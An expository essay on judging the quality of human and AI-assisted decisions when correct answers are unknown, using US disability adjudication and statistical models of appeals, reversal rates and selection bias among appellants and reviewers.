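# Measuring the quality of AI-assisted decisions when no ground truth exists

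## Decisions whose correctness cannot be checked

Courts, hospitals and public agencies make many decisions that nobody can score afterwards, because nobody has the ground truth, meaning an independently known correct answer. A weather forecaster finds out every day whether it rained, but a judge who sentences an offender, a doctor who advises against an operation or an official who rejects a benefit claim seldom finds out whether the decision was correct. People therefore judge such decisions by proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for a quality they cannot measure directly. They count how often decisions are appealed and overturned, ask an auditor to re-read the files, compare two officials on the same case, or follow what happened to the person afterwards. AI-assisted decisions, which a person makes after seeing an AI system's recommendation, score or summary, raise the same difficulty.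 An agency that buys such a system has only these proxies for finding out whether its decisions improved.

### A denied disability claim

The US Social Security Administration (SSA) pays benefits to people whose health keeps them from working. In *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication*, Glaze, Ho and colleagues (2022) put the cost at more than $200 billion for 18 million people in fiscal year 2020. They write that a typical successful claim is worth about $270,000 over a lifetime, plus public health insurance. If lower officials deny a claim twice, the claimant can ask for a hearing before one of the agency's roughly 1,500 administrative law judges.

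One such claimant might be a 51-year-old warehouse worker with a damaged spine and depression. The judge accepts that she cannot return to the warehouse, finds that she could still do light sorting work while seated, and drafts a denial. Before signing, the judge runs the draft through Insight, an SSA program that checks for roughly 30 kinds of quality issue. In its inventory of AI uses, SSA (2024) describes alerts that let adjudicators fix a problem before the case moves on. The judge clears two alerts and signs. SSA has used tools of this kind for more than 20 years, according to its web page *Super intelligence at Social Security* ("super intelligence" is the agency's current name for AI). It also plans to use federal modernisation money to improve IMAGEN, a tool for handling medical evidence, according to the Technology Modernization Fund's *Using artificial intelligence to support disability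 claim processing*.

Whether the denial was right depends on a five-step test (SSA, 2025). Officials ask whether the applicant is already working above a set level, whether her impairment is severe, whether it matches a list of conditions that generally rule out work, whether she can do her past work, and whether she can adjust to any other work in the national economy. They can award the benefit only at the third or fifth step. The warehouse worker was denied at the fifth. According to SSA's official statement of the law, the other work must exist in "significant numbers" in her region or in several regions of the country, and it does not matter whether anyone has a vacancy or would hire her.

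Under that wording, an outsider can observe almost nothing that would show whether the decision was correct. If she applies for forty jobs and gets none, a denial may still have been right, because the test leaves hiring out. If she finds a job two years later, an award may still have been right, because her back may have healed in the meantime. Insight checks the draft only for certain defects, so a clean result does not show whether the judge assessed her back correctly. The programme has no known error rate to rely on either. In 2004 *Errors in the Social Security Disability Award Process*, a summary from the NBER, a US network of economists, described the actual error rate as unknown and the latest studies of it as dating from the 1960s. Economists have produced estimates since then, but each had to use its own substitute for the correct decisions.

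### Four ways an answer can be missing

*MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for assessing AI systems without answer keys, classifies missing ground truth as unknowable, delayed, expensive or withheld. These categories cover the reasons an evaluator may lack a fact, but not disputes about the standard for judging a decision, which are often the first difficulty for courts and agencies.

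In 1988, Chief Judge Lively of a federal appeals court opened an opinion by observing that the case required the court to settle the meaning of "significant numbers". Two officials could agree on every fact about the warehouse worker, including the number of sorting jobs within fifty miles, and still disagree on whether that number is significant. More evidence would not help them. A higher court can end the argument by authority, but a different court might have ended it differently. Scientific peer review has the same problem. According to *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), collections of past reviews record judgments that reviewers reached under inconsistent standards, and nobody has verified them as correct. Developers who train an AI reviewer on those judgments and then test it against more of them learn how well it imitates reviewers, not whether its judgments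 are correct.

Sometimes the standard is clear and the fact exists, but nobody ever learns it. The defendant either fired the gun or did not, and a jury's verdict does not reveal which. An employer could in principle find out whether the warehouse worker could sort parts for eight hours a day by giving her the job for six months, but no agency runs that experiment. Some facts of this sort are too expensive to find out. Chen and colleagues give the example of having three experts each spend five hours on a single submitted paper, which would yield a very reliable judgment but which no conference could afford for every submission. In other cases an organisation could collect the information but prefers not to, as when it chooses not to track the accuracy of its human reviewers.

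A judge who releases a defendant on bail can later see whether that person returned to court or committed a new offence, but nobody can see what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Researchers call this selective labels, because the decision itself determines whether its outcome is observed. Chen and colleagues place bail among the unknowable cases, which is accurate for each detained person. It is too pessimistic for the court as a whole, since there are records of how released defendants behaved, although judges chose those defendants because they looked safer. Doctors face a similar problem whenever they choose one treatment and never see how the patient would have done on the other.

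Finally, the fact needed to judge a decision may emerge only years later. Chen and colleagues point out that an official who approves a supplier may not learn of the supplier's fraud until long afterwards. By then other causes have had time to affect the outcome, and the agency may have replaced both the official and the software, so the evidence would apply to a system no longer in use.

A single decision can have several of these gaps. The denial of the warehouse worker's claim rests on a disputed standard and on a physical capacity that nobody tested, so settling the meaning of "significant numbers" would not be enough to determine whether the denial was correct.

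### What quality can mean

People may call a decision good because it reached the correct result, was consistent with decisions in similar cases, followed sound reasoning and procedure, or had good consequences. A decision can meet any one of these standards without meeting the others.

The Social Security Administration (SSA) has itself used more than one definition of decision quality. Glaze and colleagues recount that the agency's hearings manual calls for decisions that are accurate and "legally sufficient", while SSA's Appeals Council, which reviews judges' decisions, settled on a narrower definition: factually accurate, procedurally adequate, supported by the record and compliant with policy. Most of that definition concerns the file and the reasoning, which a reviewer can inspect. The regulation on judges' decisions, reprinted in J. J. Keller's *The decision of an administrative law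 judge* (2026), has a similar emphasis. It requires a judge to issue a written decision with findings of fact and reasons, based on the preponderance of the evidence, meaning what the evidence makes more likely than not.

In practice, whether a judge followed procedure does not always show whether the result was right. When the Appeals Council's staff looked into judges' errors, they found nearly all of them inadvertent and attributed them to shortcuts. Judges skipped parts of the prescribed analysis but generally still reached a result that complied with policy. A reviewer who marks every skipped step as an error would count many harmless ones. Wrong results are harder to spot when the procedure was correct, because a judge can follow every step and write a careful opinion based on a medical report that is wrong, and nothing in the opinion will show it.

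An evaluator can study consistency, the degree to which like cases receive like decisions whoever decides them, without knowing the right decisions. In 2000, New Hampshire awarded 65% of disability claims and Texas 31%, according to the NBER summary. These figures are at best weak evidence of inconsistency, since claimants in the two states may differ in health, age and work history. In *Disability Insurance*, Low and Pistaferri (2025) come closer to comparing similar claimants. Using survey answers matched to administrative records, they found that women with a work disability were 12.8 percentage points more likely to be rejected than men with one, after controlling for health conditions, occupation and demographics. This is good evidence of unequal treatment. But equal treatment would not show that the decisions were correct, because an agency that rejected every claimant would be perfectly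 consistent.

A layperson would most naturally judge a decision by its downstream outcomes, the things that happen after it. For the warehouse worker, these might include her income, her health and whether she kept her home. None of these is part of the legal test, so someone can be ruined by a lawful denial or helped a great deal by a mistaken award.

### A good decision and a good outcome

The outcome of a single decision is a poor measure of its quality, even when outcomes are what the decision-maker is supposed to care about. Suppose a patient comes to hospital with chest pain and the tests are clear. One such patient in 500 will have a heart attack at home that a hospital stay would have prevented, but the stay itself gives one patient in 100 an infection of similar gravity. Over 10,000 such patients, sending everyone home leads to 20 heart attacks and keeping everyone in leads to 100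 infections. Discharging the patient is therefore a good decision, even if the patient turns out to be one of the 20 and the file shows a discharge followed by a heart attack. A colleague who admits the next patient on a hunch, and happens to catch a heart attack, will seem to have made the better decision. People who know how a case ended tend to let the outcome influence their judgement of the decision, which psychologists call outcome bias.

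Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, draws the same distinction and adds that outcomes measure decision quality directly only under strong assumptions, such as that the decision-maker has proper incentives and enough information to learn the true probabilities. Luck can distort the evaluation of a single hospital discharge, but it mostly averages out over 10,000 discharges. Averaging does not correct for a doctor having sicker patients to begin with, or lacking a test result that the evaluator later had.

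Helzner's method measures whether an agent's choices are coherent, without using an answer key. In a study of insurance claims, Helzner judged that no credible key was possible, since experts would have had to supply the right choices and experts differ. The standard is expected utility, the sum of the values of the possible consequences, each weighted by how probable the agent thinks it is. If option *r* has expected utility η_r, the model assumes that the agent picks it with probability exp(αη_r) / Σ exp(αη_s), where the sum runs over all the options. When α is 0, the agent chooses at random. As α grows, the agent picks the best option more reliably. With two options whose utilities differ by 0.1, the agent picks the better one about 73% of the time when α is 10 and over 99% of the time when α is 50. Helzner tested two older language models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on sorting insurance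 claims and choosing between gambles, and varied each model's randomness setting. The method detected an effect on α in two of the four combinations of model and task. Because there is no key, α measures only how well an agent's choices fit its own beliefs and values, so an official who acted faithfully on badly mistaken beliefs about back injuries would score well.

### Errors, appeals and validity

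The basic terms for error are easiest to understand through an example with invented numbers, in which the correct decisions are known. In this example, an agency decides 1,000 disability claims.

| | Claimant can work | Claimant cannot work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency awards benefit | 50 | 300 | 350 |
| Agency denies benefit | 550 | 100 | 650 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

The 50 people who received a benefit they did not qualify for are false positives, because the agency found a disability that was not there. The 100 whom it wrongly turned away are false negatives. These labels depend on what the decision-maker is looking for, so in fraud detection a false positive is an honest person suspected of fraud. The error rate is the share of all decisions that are wrong, whether or not anyone contests them, which here is 150 in 1,000, or 15%. It counts both mistakes equally, although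 a false positive wastes public money and a false negative may deprive a sick person of most of their income.

Suppose 200 of the 650 rejected claimants appeal. The appeal rate, the share of decisions that someone contests, is then 20% of all decisions or about 31% of denials, so a published figure is hard to interpret without knowing which base it uses. If the reviewer overturns 80 of the 200, the reversal rate, the share of appealed decisions that the reviewer overturns, is 40%. The same year's work can have an error rate of 15% and a reversal rate of 40% because the reversal rate covers only appealed decisions. Reviewers also make mistakes, and some of those 80 denials may have been right. Many appeal bodies can also remand a case, or send it back for a new decision, and a reversal rate that counts remands will be higher than one that does not.

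Validity is how well a proxy tracks the quality it is meant to stand for. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) separate the outcome decision-makers care about, Y*, from the recorded label that stands in for it, Y. Builders of predictive systems have used the cost of a patient's care in place of medical need, and re-arrest in place of reoffending. The gap between Y* and Y need not be random, because people with poor access to care cost less than their illness warrants, and the police catch some offenders more often than others. Remand rates are also an imperfect proxy. Glaze and colleagues observe that reviewers vary too, so the rate can rise because reviewers became stricter, even if the judges' decisions have not changed. Validity also depends on which meaning of quality is being measured. A fall in Insight alerts may be decent evidence of tidier procedure but very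 weak evidence that fewer disabled people are losing their claims.

### The person, the AI and the two together

When a person makes decisions with the help of AI, an evaluator has to specify whose decisions are being tested. Guerdan and colleagues use separate symbols for the human decision, the algorithm's prediction and the joint decision that results. The separation matters because the person often knows things that the software does not, such as what a social worker heard on the phone that morning. The person may also accept the software's mistakes or reject its good advice. An evaluator therefore can't tell how well they do together from the accuracy of either one alone.

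*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of research on AI help with fact-checking. Benchmark studies test the system, but they do not show whether its output improves anyone's judgment. Team studies measure how well a person and the AI do together while the help is available. Neither kind shows how well people judge new claims later, without the help. That gap could matter a good deal to an agency, because its officials may have to manage when the software is down.

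Public bodies tend to promise that a person remains in charge. The Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Emerging Technology, and Disability Benefits' *Phase One Report* (2025) includes priority for human decision-making among its four principles for disability claims. Robles (2026), in *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say*, reported a similar assurance from the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Robles also reported Representative Nikki Budzinski's complaint that, according to some of the department's employees, its claims technology produces incorrect information. If those employees are right, a test of the software alone would count the false statements, but the effect on veterans depends on how many of those statements the staff catch. Only a test of staff working with the software can measure that.

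Chen and colleagues consider an organisation where two people score each application from 1 to 5 on several criteria, and a third steps in when their weighted totals differ by more than a set amount, such as one point. The organisation wants to replace one of the two with a language model. Since nobody knows whether the old scores were correct, Chen and colleagues propose accepting the human pair as a tolerable baseline and estimating only the difference in risk, ΔR = R_new − R_baseline. This is a sensible way to make a purchasing decision, but it cannot show whether the human pair was any good. Chen and colleagues also warn that agreement between two systems may be worthless as evidence if one of them was trained on the other's data, which would be true of a language model trained on the organisation's past scores. Because the result depends on the comparison, an evaluation of the new arrangement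 should state whether its figures describe the people alone, the model alone or the mixed pair, and which of these was the baseline.

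## What an appeal or reversal rate can reveal in theory

Many courts and agencies already count their appeals, so appeal and reversal rates are the easiest proxies for decision quality to obtain. How much we can infer from them about the error rate depends on who chooses to appeal and how accurate the reviewers are, and published statistics seldom cover either.

### The reversal rate as a formula

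Suppose that every decision is either right or wrong, and call the error rate e. Let a_w be the chance that someone appeals a wrong decision and a_r the chance that someone appeals a right one. Reviewers overturn a wrong decision on appeal with probability r_w and a right one with probability r_r. Wrong decisions that someone appeals then make up a share e·a_w of all decisions, and right decisions that someone appeals make up (1−e)·a_r. Together they give the appeal rate:

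A = e·a_w + (1−e)·a_r

Dividing reversals by appeals gives the reversal rate:

R = (e·a_w·r_w + (1−e)·a_r·r_r) / (e·a_w + (1−e)·a_r)

An agency normally knows A and R but none of the five quantities on the right-hand side. Two equations cannot determine five unknowns, so many error rates are consistent with the same published figures.

The formula is easier to interpret in terms of s, the share of appealed decisions that are wrong. It then becomes R = r_r + s·(r_w − r_r). If reviewers were perfect, R would simply equal s. But s is not the error rate, because people choose which decisions to appeal. The two are related by

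s/(1−s) = e/(1−e) × a_w/a_r

The odds that an appealed decision is wrong equal the odds that any given decision is wrong, multiplied by how many times more likely people are to appeal a wrong decision than a right one.

### Two agencies with the same appeal rate

Two hypothetical agencies each make 1,000 decisions a year. In both, reviewers overturn 90% of the wrong decisions that reach them and 5% of the right ones. Agency X makes 50 errors. People appeal 60% of its wrong decisions and 2% of its right ones. Agency Y makes 300 errors, and people appeal 5% of its decisions, whether right or wrong.

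| | Agency X | Agency Y |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 50 | 300 |
| Wrong decisions appealed | 30 | 15 |
| Right decisions appealed | 19 | 35 |
| Appeal rate | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Expected reversals | 27.95 | 15.25 |
| Reversal rate | 57% | 30.5% |

The published figures make X look like the worse agency, although Y makes six times as many errors. After all appeals, 23 of X's errors still stand, compared with more than 280 of Y's.

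X looks bad because its claimants are good at recognising errors. They are 30 times as likely to appeal a wrong decision as a right one, so wrong decisions are overrepresented among appeals, and the reversal rate is more than eleven times the error rate. Y's reversal rate is close to its true error rate of 30% only because its claimants appeal indiscriminately, which makes the appeals roughly a random sample of its decisions.

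Knowing how accurate the reviewers are would not make the comparison valid. An agency with 300 errors would publish the same figures as X if 10% of the people it had wronged and 2.7% of the others appealed.

### Bounds on the error rate

Although the two rates do not determine e, they do limit it once an evaluator makes some assumption about the reviewers. Suppose reviewers are right about every appealed case, so that r_w is 1 and r_r is 0. Every reversal then identifies an error, and the error rate must be at least A·R. Nobody has checked the decisions that went unappealed, which are a share 1−A of the total, and they could all be right or all be wrong. The bounds, meaning the lowest and highest values that the data allow, are therefore

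A·R ≤ e ≤ A·R + (1 − A)

For X these bounds are 2.8% and 97.9%, and for Y they are 1.5% and 96.5%. The gap between them is always 1−A, so when people appeal only one decision in twenty, the bounds are 95 percentage points apart whatever the reversal rate. The bounds are similarly wide for any body with a low appeal rate, including health insurers.

An evaluator can narrow the range by assuming that people are at least as likely to appeal a wrong decision as a right one. The error rate then cannot exceed the reversal rate, and the ranges become 2.8% to 57% for X and 1.5% to 30.5% for Y. These still overlap for most of their length, so they do not show which agency has the higher error rate. The assumption is also doubtful in some programmes. If an agency's errors fall mainly on claimants too ill or confused to fill in an appeal form, its error rate could be higher than its reversal rate.

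Bounds also apply only to decisions that someone could have appealed. In *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives*, Shavell (2006) gives the example of Social Security, where only the claimant can appeal, so nobody contests a decision in the claimant's favour. An evaluator can therefore bound wrongful denials of disability benefit, but appeals provide no information about wrongful awards.

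Studies of reversals often assume that reviewers are perfect, as Halberstam notes in *Trial and Error* (2015), but this is a strong assumption. Suppose that 80% of the decisions a court reviews are right. If the reviewing judges are correct 90% of the time, they reverse 26% of the cases, 18% correctly and 8% by mistake. If they are correct only 80% of the time, they reverse 32%, half of them by mistake. The reversal rate is higher because the reviewers are worse, even though the lower courts' decisions are the same. Halberstam studied the highest courts of the US states, where panels of five judges reversed 28% of the decisions they reviewed and larger panels reversed more. Halberstam concluded that the larger panels reversed more because they were less accurate, after assuming that panel size was unrelated to the merits of the cases and finding only marginal support for other explanations.

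### Priest and Klein on which disputes reach judgment

So far a_w and a_r have been fixed numbers, but people decide whether to fight a case partly by predicting who will win. *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (Priest and Klein, 1984) models that choice for lawsuits, and *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (Klerman and Lee, 2025) explains the model clearly.

The model places each dispute on a line, according to how far the defendant's conduct departed from what the law requires. One point on the line is the legal standard. The plaintiff would win every case on one side of it and lose every case on the other. Neither party knows exactly where their case lies. Each makes an estimate with a normally distributed error of known size, and works out from it the chance that the plaintiff would win: P_p for the plaintiff and P_d for the defendant. If J is the amount at stake, C the two sides'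 combined cost of a trial and S their combined cost of settling, the parties go to trial only when

P_p − P_d > (C − S)/J

The parties litigate when the plaintiff rates the plaintiff's chance of winning higher than the defendant does, by a margin larger than the savings from settling divided by the stake.

Suppose that $100,000 is at stake and a trial costs each side $10,000 more than settling. The parties will then go to trial only if the plaintiff's estimate of the plaintiff's chance of winning exceeds the defendant's by more than 20 percentage points. A plaintiff who places the case exactly on the legal standard sees a 50% chance of winning, and a defendant whose estimate is one standard deviation more favourable to the defence puts that chance at 16%. The plaintiff expects to come away from a trial with $40,000, and the defendant expects it to cost $26,000, so no settlement suits both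 and they go to trial. Now shift both estimates two standard deviations in the defendant's favour. The plaintiff's chances become about 2% and 0.1%, a gap of only two points, so the parties settle. The same disagreement about the facts therefore leads to trial when the case is close but to settlement when it is clear.

If the parties predict outcomes well, only cases very close to the legal standard produce enough disagreement for a trial. Whatever the overall distribution of disputes, about as many of these close cases fall on one side of the standard as on the other, so plaintiffs win about half of the trials. The win rate approaches 50% as the parties' errors shrink to zero. If a new law favours plaintiffs, the parties settle the cases that have become clear and go to trial over a new set of close ones, and the win rate returns to about half. By the same logic, if the losing side dropped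 hopeless appeals and the winning side conceded strong ones, a reversal rate could stay near 50% whether the lower court was careful or careless.

The 50% result requires both sides to have the same amount at stake. A doctor accused of malpractice may lose their reputation as well as money, and so will pay to settle cases that are only slightly unfavourable, which leaves plaintiffs winning less than half of those tried. The result also requires both sides to predict trial outcomes very accurately. Priest and Klein thought this realistic because only about 1% of American cases went to trial, and they inferred that the other 99% settled. Klerman and Lee point out that judges dispose of many cases without a trial, and put the settlement rate at around two-thirds in the United States and often 20% or lower elsewhere. Most studies have found win rates other than 50%. *The Selection Hypothesis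 and the Relationship between Trial and Plaintiff Victory* (Waldfogel, 1995) found rates close to 50% where trials were rare and far from 50% where they were common, which is consistent with the model.

The broader claim, that litigated cases are not a random sample of disputes, has held up much better. One test uses private criminal prosecutions in the thirteenth century, when judges began to take jury verdicts even when the parties had already settled. Juries found defendants guilty in 82% of the litigated cases but only 37% of the settled ones. New York injury claims provide some contrary evidence, since the expected value of a trial award was almost identical to the average settlement.

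The prediction of 50% applies only weakly to a benefit agency. A rejected disability claimant normally has no opposing litigant to bargain with, so the settlements that remove easy cases from litigation are mostly missing.

### Shavell on appeals as a sorting device

Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, argued that selection is what makes appeals worth having. People who lose a case often know whether a mistake occurred, and letting them start the appeal uses that knowledge while requiring the higher tribunal to hear only a small share of cases.

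Appeals sort decisions perfectly when the cost of appealing, c, is less than a losing party's expected gain from appealing a wrong decision, G_w, but more than the expected gain from appealing a right one, G_r (G_w > c > G_r). People then appeal all the wrong decisions and none of the right ones. With the reviewers of the two invented agencies and a claim worth $10,000, G_w is $9,000 and G_r is $500. If an appeal costs $200, every loser will appeal, but an added fee of $1,000 restores the sorting. If it costs $12,000, nobody will appeal, but a subsidy of $5,000 restores the sorting. Shavell's *Reply to a Comment on "The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction"* (1996) shows that a suitable fee or subsidy always exists.

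Under perfect sorting, a_w is 1 and a_r is 0. Contrary to the usual reading of the statistics, the appeal rate then equals the error rate. The reversal rate equals r_w, the reviewers' success in recognising errors, and does not depend on the number of errors. Agency X would have 50 appeals and Agency Y 300, and both would have a reversal rate of 90%.

Real systems are far from this. *On the Design of the Appeals Process* (Shavell, 2010) reports that about three-quarters of American appeals fail. If only wrong decisions were appealed, reviewers would be missing three out of every four errors. More likely, many people appeal correct decisions because they misjudge their chances or because the stakes make even a small chance worth pursuing. If a disability award is worth $270,000 over a lifetime, a 5% chance of reversal is worth $13,500. No agency could charge sick people a fee large enough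 to deter such appeals.

Edward Schwartz objected that if only the victims of errors appeal, a judge could infer from the appeal itself that the decision was wrong and reverse it without reading the file. Shavell's reply was that appeals would then stop separating wrong decisions from correct ones, since anyone who lost could win by appealing. Chopard, Marion and Roussey, in *Does the Appeals Process Lower the Occurrence of Legal Errors?* (2014), repeat this reply and adopt Shavell's assumption that reviewers judge each case afresh.

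Shavell's 2006 article adds the complication that judges can anticipate appeals and adjust their decisions to avoid them. Suppose the correct award is $50,000, an appeal costs either party $8,000, and the judge would privately prefer to award $30,000. The plaintiff would appeal an award of $30,000 but has nothing to gain by appealing an award of $42,000, so the judge awards $42,000. Every award by such a judge is $8,000 too low, yet the appeal rate is zero. The threat of appeal has reduced the error from $20,000 to $8,000, but you cannot see either the improvement or the remaining error from the appeal rate. In practice judges cannot predict appeals so exactly, and some occur.

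### Hübert on appeals that encourage errors

In Shavell's account, the threat of appeal pushes judges towards the correct decision. *Biased Judgments without Biased Judges* (Hübert 2019) describes conditions under which the same threat pushes them away from it. The judge in this model has no preference between the parties and wants the right side to win, but also dislikes being reversed. Filing an appeal is free, but finding a mistake that will convince the higher court takes effort, which is less of a burden for the party with more resources.

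Hübert writes δ for the value the judge places on a correct final outcome and k for the judge's loss from a reversal. When k is larger than δ, the judge leans towards the stronger party. In one of Hübert's illustrations, δ is 1, k is 6, and effort costs the plaintiff nearly twice as much as the defendant. Suppose the judge thinks there is a 55% chance that the plaintiff is in the right. If the judge rules for the defendant and is mistaken, the plaintiff has about a 28% chance of proving it. If the judge rules for the plaintiff and is mistaken, the better-funded defendant has about a 41% chance. The risk of reversal is therefore 15% for a ruling in the defendant's favour and 18% for a ruling in the plaintiff's favour. The judge rules for the defendant, although the plaintiff probably deserves to win, and would rule for the plaintiff only if the plaintiff's chance of being right were at least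 about 56%.

In these close cases, the judge chooses the ruling that is more often wrong but less often reversed. After appeals, an error remains in about 40% of the cases where the judge rules for the defendant, but would remain in about 27% if the judge ruled for the plaintiff. An evaluator relying on the reversal rate would prefer the worse ruling.

When k is smaller than δ, the judge leans towards the weaker party instead, because a strong loser is good at finding mistakes. Such a judge also works less on the case than if there were no appeals, relying on the loser to check the decision. A judge who fears reversal works harder. Chopard and colleagues reach a similar result for criminal trials, where appeals make decision-makers who worry about their reputations work harder and can make those who care mainly about the final verdict work less.

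Hübert's model is theoretical, and Hübert does not test it on data. It assumes that both courts agree on the law and that the higher court defers to the trial judge unless someone demonstrates an error. The judge's lean towards one party affects only cases in which the judge is unsure. But the assumption that judges dislike reversal is reasonable, and many judges hear cases between a large organisation and a person without a lawyer.

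### When a change in the reversal rate signals a change in quality

Comparing an agency with itself over time is more promising than comparing two agencies, because some of the unknowns may stay the same. By the formula, R rises with e if r_w is greater than r_r and if r_w, r_r and the ratio a_w/a_r all stay constant. The appeal probabilities can both change as long as their ratio does not. For example, if clearer instructions for appealing led every group of claimants to appeal twice as often, the reversal rate would not change.

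Suppose Agency X's errors double from 50 to 100 and nothing else changes. Its reversal rate rises from 57% to 70%, which correctly indicates that its decisions have become worse. But the rate would also reach 70% if X still made 50 errors and appeals against right decisions fell from 19 to 9. The appeal rate helps to distinguish the two cases, since it would rise to 7.8% in the first and fall to 3.9% in the second. Even a real increase in errors can be hard to distinguish from chance, however. With 49 appeals in one year and 78 in the next, the standard error of the difference between the two reversal rates is about nine points, so a rise of 13 points could easily be due to chance.

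The conditions fail in several ordinary ways. A new set of reviewers changes r_w and r_r, and so does a new standard of review, the rule for how wrong a decision must be before a reviewer may overturn it. The mix of cases can also shift. *The Curious Incident of the Falling Win Rate* (Lahav and Siegelman, 2019) attributes perhaps 60% of a ten-year fall in plaintiffs' win rates in US federal courts to growth in the kinds of case that plaintiffs usually lose. Where reviewers choose their own cases, their choices also affect the reversal rate. Kastellec and Lax (2008), in *Case Selection and the Study of Judicial Politics*, think case selection is the more likely reason that the US Supreme Court reversed around 60% of the cases it heard in the twentieth century and the federal courts of appeals only about 30%.

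Scholars disagree about how often the conditions hold. Klerman and Lee argue in *Inferences from Litigated Cases* (2014) that selection shrinks changes in win rates but does not eliminate them, so researchers can sometimes use those changes to infer that the law has changed. Gelbach replies in *The Reduced Form of Litigation Models and the Plaintiff's Win Rate* (2016) that it is hard to tell when this works. Gelbach's caution seems right for anyone who has only the appeal and reversal rates, but Klerman and Lee's optimism is more reasonable where there is separate evidence about who appeals and how reviewers behave.

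Introducing an AI system is likely to change several of these quantities at once. Suppose Agency X starts using software that drafts more persuasive denial letters, and its officials still make 50 errors. If the people it has wronged now appeal 30% of the time instead of 60%, the appeal rate falls from 4.9% to 3.4% and the reversal rate from 57% to about 43%. Or suppose the software tidies up the reasoning in each file, and reviewers who look mainly at the reasoning now catch only 60% of the errors that reach them. If people appeal at the original rates, the reversal rate falls to about 39%. In both cases the agency could report a marked improvement even though its decisions were no more accurate.

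## Court records: who appeals and what gets reversed

Legal scholars have studied the appeal records of American courts for decades, usually to learn how judges and litigants behave rather than to measure error rates. Their studies are still the best evidence of how much the choice to appeal and the habits of reviewers distort reversal rates.

### Defendants win more appeals than plaintiffs

*Appeal from Jury or Judge Trial* (2001), by Kevin Clermont and Theodore Eisenberg, matches US federal trial records to the records of the appeals that followed. It covers thirteen categories of contract and tort cases (torts are civil wrongs such as negligence) that ended between fiscal years 1988 and 1997, and it counts remands and partial reversals as reversals. Defendants who appealed after losing to a jury won 31% of the time, compared with 13% for plaintiffs. In regressions that controlled for case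 type, year, district and whether a judge or jury had decided the case, the side that won at trial was the only variable with an important effect on the reversal rate.

Clermont and Eisenberg thought this gap arose because appeal judges suspect juries of siding with injured people against large defendants, and lean the other way to compensate. Taken at face value, the figures would instead mean that juries make far more mistakes in favour of plaintiffs than against them. Clermont and Eisenberg reasoned that, if their explanation was right, the gap should be widest in personal injury cases decided by juries and narrowest in other cases decided by judges, and they found this pattern.

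In *Beware of Numbers (and Unsupported Claims of Judicial Bias)* (2002), Edwards, a judge on a federal appeals court, and Elliott, special counsel there, called the argument specious. They said plaintiffs and defendants bring different kinds of appeal. Plaintiffs usually carry the burden of proof, so a losing plaintiff often has to argue that the jury misread the evidence, and appeal judges must defer heavily to findings of fact. Defendants more often claim errors of law, which appeal judges decide afresh.

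This difference could account for the whole gap. Suppose that half of each side's appeals concern a wrong verdict, and that appeal judges reverse 80% of errors of law, 10% of errors of fact and no correct verdicts. If 37 of every 100 appeals by defendants concern an error of law and 13 an error of fact, about 31 succeed. If the numbers for plaintiffs are 11 and 39, about 13 succeed. The success rates differ even though half of each side's appeals were justified and the judges applied the same rules to both.

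Edwards and Elliott had no such data either. They relied on their experience of appeals, and suggested that researchers could settle the question by reading the briefs and opinions and coding which arguments each side made. They had better support for their criticism of the records, which contain names, dates, subject and outcome but not the issues the parties argued. Clermont and Eisenberg at first assumed that the losing side filed every appeal. When they checked the parties' names, they found that plaintiffs had filed more than a quarter of the appeals from judgments in plaintiffs' favour, and they dropped those cases.

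In *Plaintiphobia in State Courts?* (2009), Eisenberg and Michael Heise looked for the same gap in state courts. They followed 8,038 civil trials in 46 large counties, which led to 549 concluded appeals. Appeal courts reversed 41.5% of the trials that defendants appealed and 21.5% of those that plaintiffs appealed. They reversed 33.7% of appealed jury trials and 27.5% of appealed judge trials. Eisenberg and Heise again concluded that selection alone could not explain the results and that appeal judges' attitudes probably played a part.

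This follow-up makes it very unlikely that the gap is a quirk of federal records. Its cause is less clear, because plaintiffs carry the burden of proof in state courts too. The difference in arguments probably explains a good part of the gap, since the standard of review requires judges to treat questions of fact and questions of law differently. But Clermont and Eisenberg had to infer judges' suspicion of juries from outcomes.

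Whichever side is right, the reversal rate depends on who appeals, which is a problem for an evaluator. At the federal jury-trial rates, a court where defendants file half of the appeals would have a reversal rate of 22%. If defendants filed four-fifths, the rate would be about 27%, even if the juries were just as careful.

### Reviewers who seldom reverse

American federal appeals courts uphold most of the decisions they review. Chris Guthrie and Tracey George named this the affirmance effect and considered several explanations for it in *The Futility of Appeal* (2005). Losing parties may bring many weak appeals. But psychologists have also found that people tend to prefer the status quo, and that they feel less responsible for harm they allow than for harm they cause. A judge with these tendencies would let doubtful decisions stand.

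Howell (2026) reports in *Does Judicial Capacity Affect Appellate Outcomes?* that appellants win at least something in under 10% of American appeals. A 10% reversal rate could mean that one appealed decision in ten is wrong and reviewers catch every one, or that half are wrong and reviewers catch one in five.

Reviewers' workload may also matter. Howell suspects that busy appeal judges use the low success rate as a shortcut and presume that the lower court was right. The main evidence that workload has an effect is a 2011 article by Huang, who studied a surge of immigration cases into two federal appeals courts after 2001. Those courts then reversed fewer of their ordinary civil appeals. This evidence is only suggestive, but it is hard to see why trial judges in those regions would have become more accurate just as the appeal judges became busier.

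Appeal judges may also hold different political views from the judges they review. Epstein, Landes and Posner (2013) found that more conservative appeal panels were more likely to reverse more liberal decisions (cited in Sen 2015, *Is Justice Really Blind?*). A trial judge's reversal rate can therefore change when a president appoints new appeal judges, even if the trial judge decides cases the same way as before.

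Sen compared Black and white judges, using data on about 1,500 federal trial judges and what happened to the cases they decided between 2000 and 2012. Appeal courts overturned the decisions of Black judges up to 10 percentage points more often than those of similar white judges. The gap remained after Sen accounted for the judges' politics, education, professional experience and qualification ratings from the American Bar Association. Sen estimates that appeal courts would have reversed about 2,800 fewer of the Black judges' decisions if they had applied the white judges' reversal rate.

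Sen found that the gap was about the same before more conservative panels, which suggests that ideology did not cause it. Civil rights cases, where earlier researchers had found that Black judges vote differently, did not explain it either. Sen concluded that the gap probably had several causes, possibly including implicit bias among appeal judges. The finding itself is in dispute, because Epstein, Landes and Posner found no relationship between a trial judge's minority status and reversals.

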